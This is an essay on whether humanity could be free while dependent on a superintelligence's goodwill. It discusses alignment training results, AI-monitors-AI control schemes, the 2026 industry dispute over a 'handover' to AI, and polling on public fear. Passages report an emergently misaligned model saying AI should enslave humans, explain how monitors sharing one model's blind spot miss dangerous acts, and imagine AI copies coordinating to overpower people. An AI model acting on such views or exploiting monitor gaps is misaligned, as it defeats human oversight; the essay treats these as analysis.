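By contrast, Malcolm Bull, a historian of ideas at Oxford, argues in *On Mercy* (2019) that depending on others' mercy is a normal part of life. In *Why humans need mercy more than justice to survive*, an Irish Times interview about the book, he says that people often live without justice but that "without mercy we are dead". Nobody can defend themselves against every threat at all times, he argues, so everyone's survival depends on others not using their full power to harm. He also says that every country without nuclear weapons is already at the mercy of those that have them. On this view, living at a superintelligence's mercy would be a more extreme form of a familiar condition, and the sensible response is to make the machine merciful.

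Bull is right that defence alone can't explain why most people survive. The world's homicide rate is only about six per 100,000 people a year, even though most people have the means to kill. But some would-be killers are held back by fear of prison or revenge rather than by mercy, and nuclear powers have to consider how other nuclear powers would respond to an attack. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

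Bull's comparison works better for the individual than for the species, because people today depend on the restraint of many separate people, and when one of them turns violent, most others are unharmed. Suppose instead that a single power could kill everyone and had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year. The chance that it would do so within a century is about 9.5%. If 1,000 independent powers each ruled a thousandth of humanity and had the same 0.1% annual chance of killing their own subjects, each person would face the same risk, but humanity as a whole would almost certainly survive the century.

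In a related objection to Pettit, the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that enough people acting together could overpower anyone, so if the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, everyone is dominated and freedom is impossible. One reply is that an unorganised crowd is not an agent and has nobody in its power. That seems reasonable for human crowds, but it would not apply to thousands of copies of one AI that could agree on a plan in seconds.

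### Making goodwill dependable

Alignment training is the most direct way to make an AI's goodwill last. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the models' scores, but it made no difference in separate audits. Learning to reason about ethics therefore seems to carry over to new situations better than practising the right answers.

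Other results are less encouraging. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But harmful training can change behaviour well outside the trained task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. It then gave misaligned answers to selected questions about other subjects around 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans.

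All these experiments involved models that people could still correct. People who depend on an AI's goodwill most need to know how it would behave once nobody could correct it, and no one can safely test that in advance. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, said publicly in September that he thought there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. According to Fortune (2026), he added that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Alignment training may make today's models pleasant and useful, but people can't yet reasonably trust their lives to it.

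Another approach is for people to keep control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak in which aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and prevent them from becoming powerful enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path because it requires a limit on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

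Checks are much weaker if the AIs have the same flaws. If three monitors each miss one dangerous act in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they are copies of one model and share its blind spot, all three will miss the same one in ten. This approach could make people safer without making them free, because they would also depend on the monitors' goodwill.

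Sparrow's objection would be addressed only if humans had a lasting power to contest decisions, and a British case shows how much that requires. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, largely because a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. After 555 postmasters sued the Post Office, a judge found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

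The postmasters won, after about two decades, because independent experts could examine the software, a judge could understand the experts, and the Post Office had to obey the judge. With a superintelligence, the first two steps might be impossible. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. People who can't understand a decision may not know they have grounds to contest it.

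### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should give up. Critics call a future in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI a "handover". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who said that this was not his preferred outcome but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI decide where it and humanity should go, provided people were first satisfied that its aims matched their own.

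The argument became a dispute between companies on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument for doing so resembles the one for self-driving cars. If an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping people in charge leads to avoidable deaths.

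Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that when lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Elon Musk has repeated his view that people will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, though he has backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

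Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

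Readers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements, whereas Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought Amodei's writing supported the opposite reading. All the companies involved had commercial reasons to look trustworthy, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time the week before.

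The executives' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Castro reports that Altman, too, called a gradual handover "a terrible idea", and both companies sell systems that take over more tasks every year. Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is sensible for a single task but harder to maintain for thousands. If machines decide every loan, benefit claim and arrest, they do much of a government's work even if parliament still meets. A better dividing line, from Pettit's theory, is whether people can overrule the machine and enforce their decision. A regulator can take a fleet of self-driving cars off the road, so the cars don't dominate their passengers.

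Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the industry has largely accepted that machines will come to direct society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Mowshowitz says the companies know that handing control to AI is unpopular but have no workable alternative. The only one he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

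On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also conceded much of Sparrow's point, warning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

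This proposal comes closer to what Pettit's theory requires than better alignment training does, because it would limit the machines' advantage and not just improve their intentions. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may track ability fairly well, but it does not measure how much power people have given the model.

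### Whether dependence breeds fear

Sparrow predicts that people who know they survive only because a machine allows it may live in fear and find it harder to make plans. Polls show that Americans dislike the prospect. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo paraphrases the questions, and a phrase such as "run by" could easily affect the answers.

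General questions about AI get similar results. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans said they were "more concerned than excited" about AI and 9% said they were "more excited than concerned". Another 37% chose the middle answer. Roser (2026) says in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that many people do this when a survey offers one. In five national polls from 2026, each with different wording, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

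These polls are weak evidence for Sparrow's prediction, because people can object to a master without being afraid of one. They also measure attitudes to something few respondents have experienced. People who already live under governments they can't vote out are a better test. In 2024 Gallup asked people around the world whether they felt safe walking alone at night where they lived. More than 90% said yes in China, Tajikistan, Oman and Saudi Arabia, compared with about 70% in the United States.

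Some people in those countries may hesitate to admit fear to an interviewer, but the question is about the streets, not the government. A ruler nobody can remove may protect people very well from each other, and those people may rarely think about what the ruler could do to them. So domination alone doesn't seem to produce everyday fear. A superintelligence that kept order and left people alone might not frighten them much either.

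Comfort might instead make people less willing to accept dependence. In surveys covering dozens of countries, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart found that people who grew up taking survival for granted gave higher priority to free choice and having a say in decisions. People kept safe and well fed by machines could come to resent their dependence more than their grandparents did. This prediction calls for caution, though, because decades of comfort have not led to democracy in the rich Gulf monarchies.

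Fear of losing a livelihood has clearer political effects. Yotam Margalit (2013) interviewed the same Americans several times during and after the 2007–09 recession. Those who lost their jobs became more supportive of welfare spending, but the effect faded as their situation improved. Massimo Anelli and colleagues (2021) found that western Europeans whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support radical-right parties.

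People also react to imagined job losses. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries. A majority in each country wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when respondents read that jobs would disappear without raising profits, and much lower when they read that new jobs would also appear. The pattern held across the political spectrum.

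Physical threats can make people accept more domination. Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay (2011) found that Americans who did not normally favour authoritarian policies became more willing to restrict civil liberties when they felt threatened by terrorism. Fear may therefore lead to dependence as well as result from it. After a serious attack by criminals using AI, frightened voters might give a powerful system more control over policing and worry less about whether they could take that control back.
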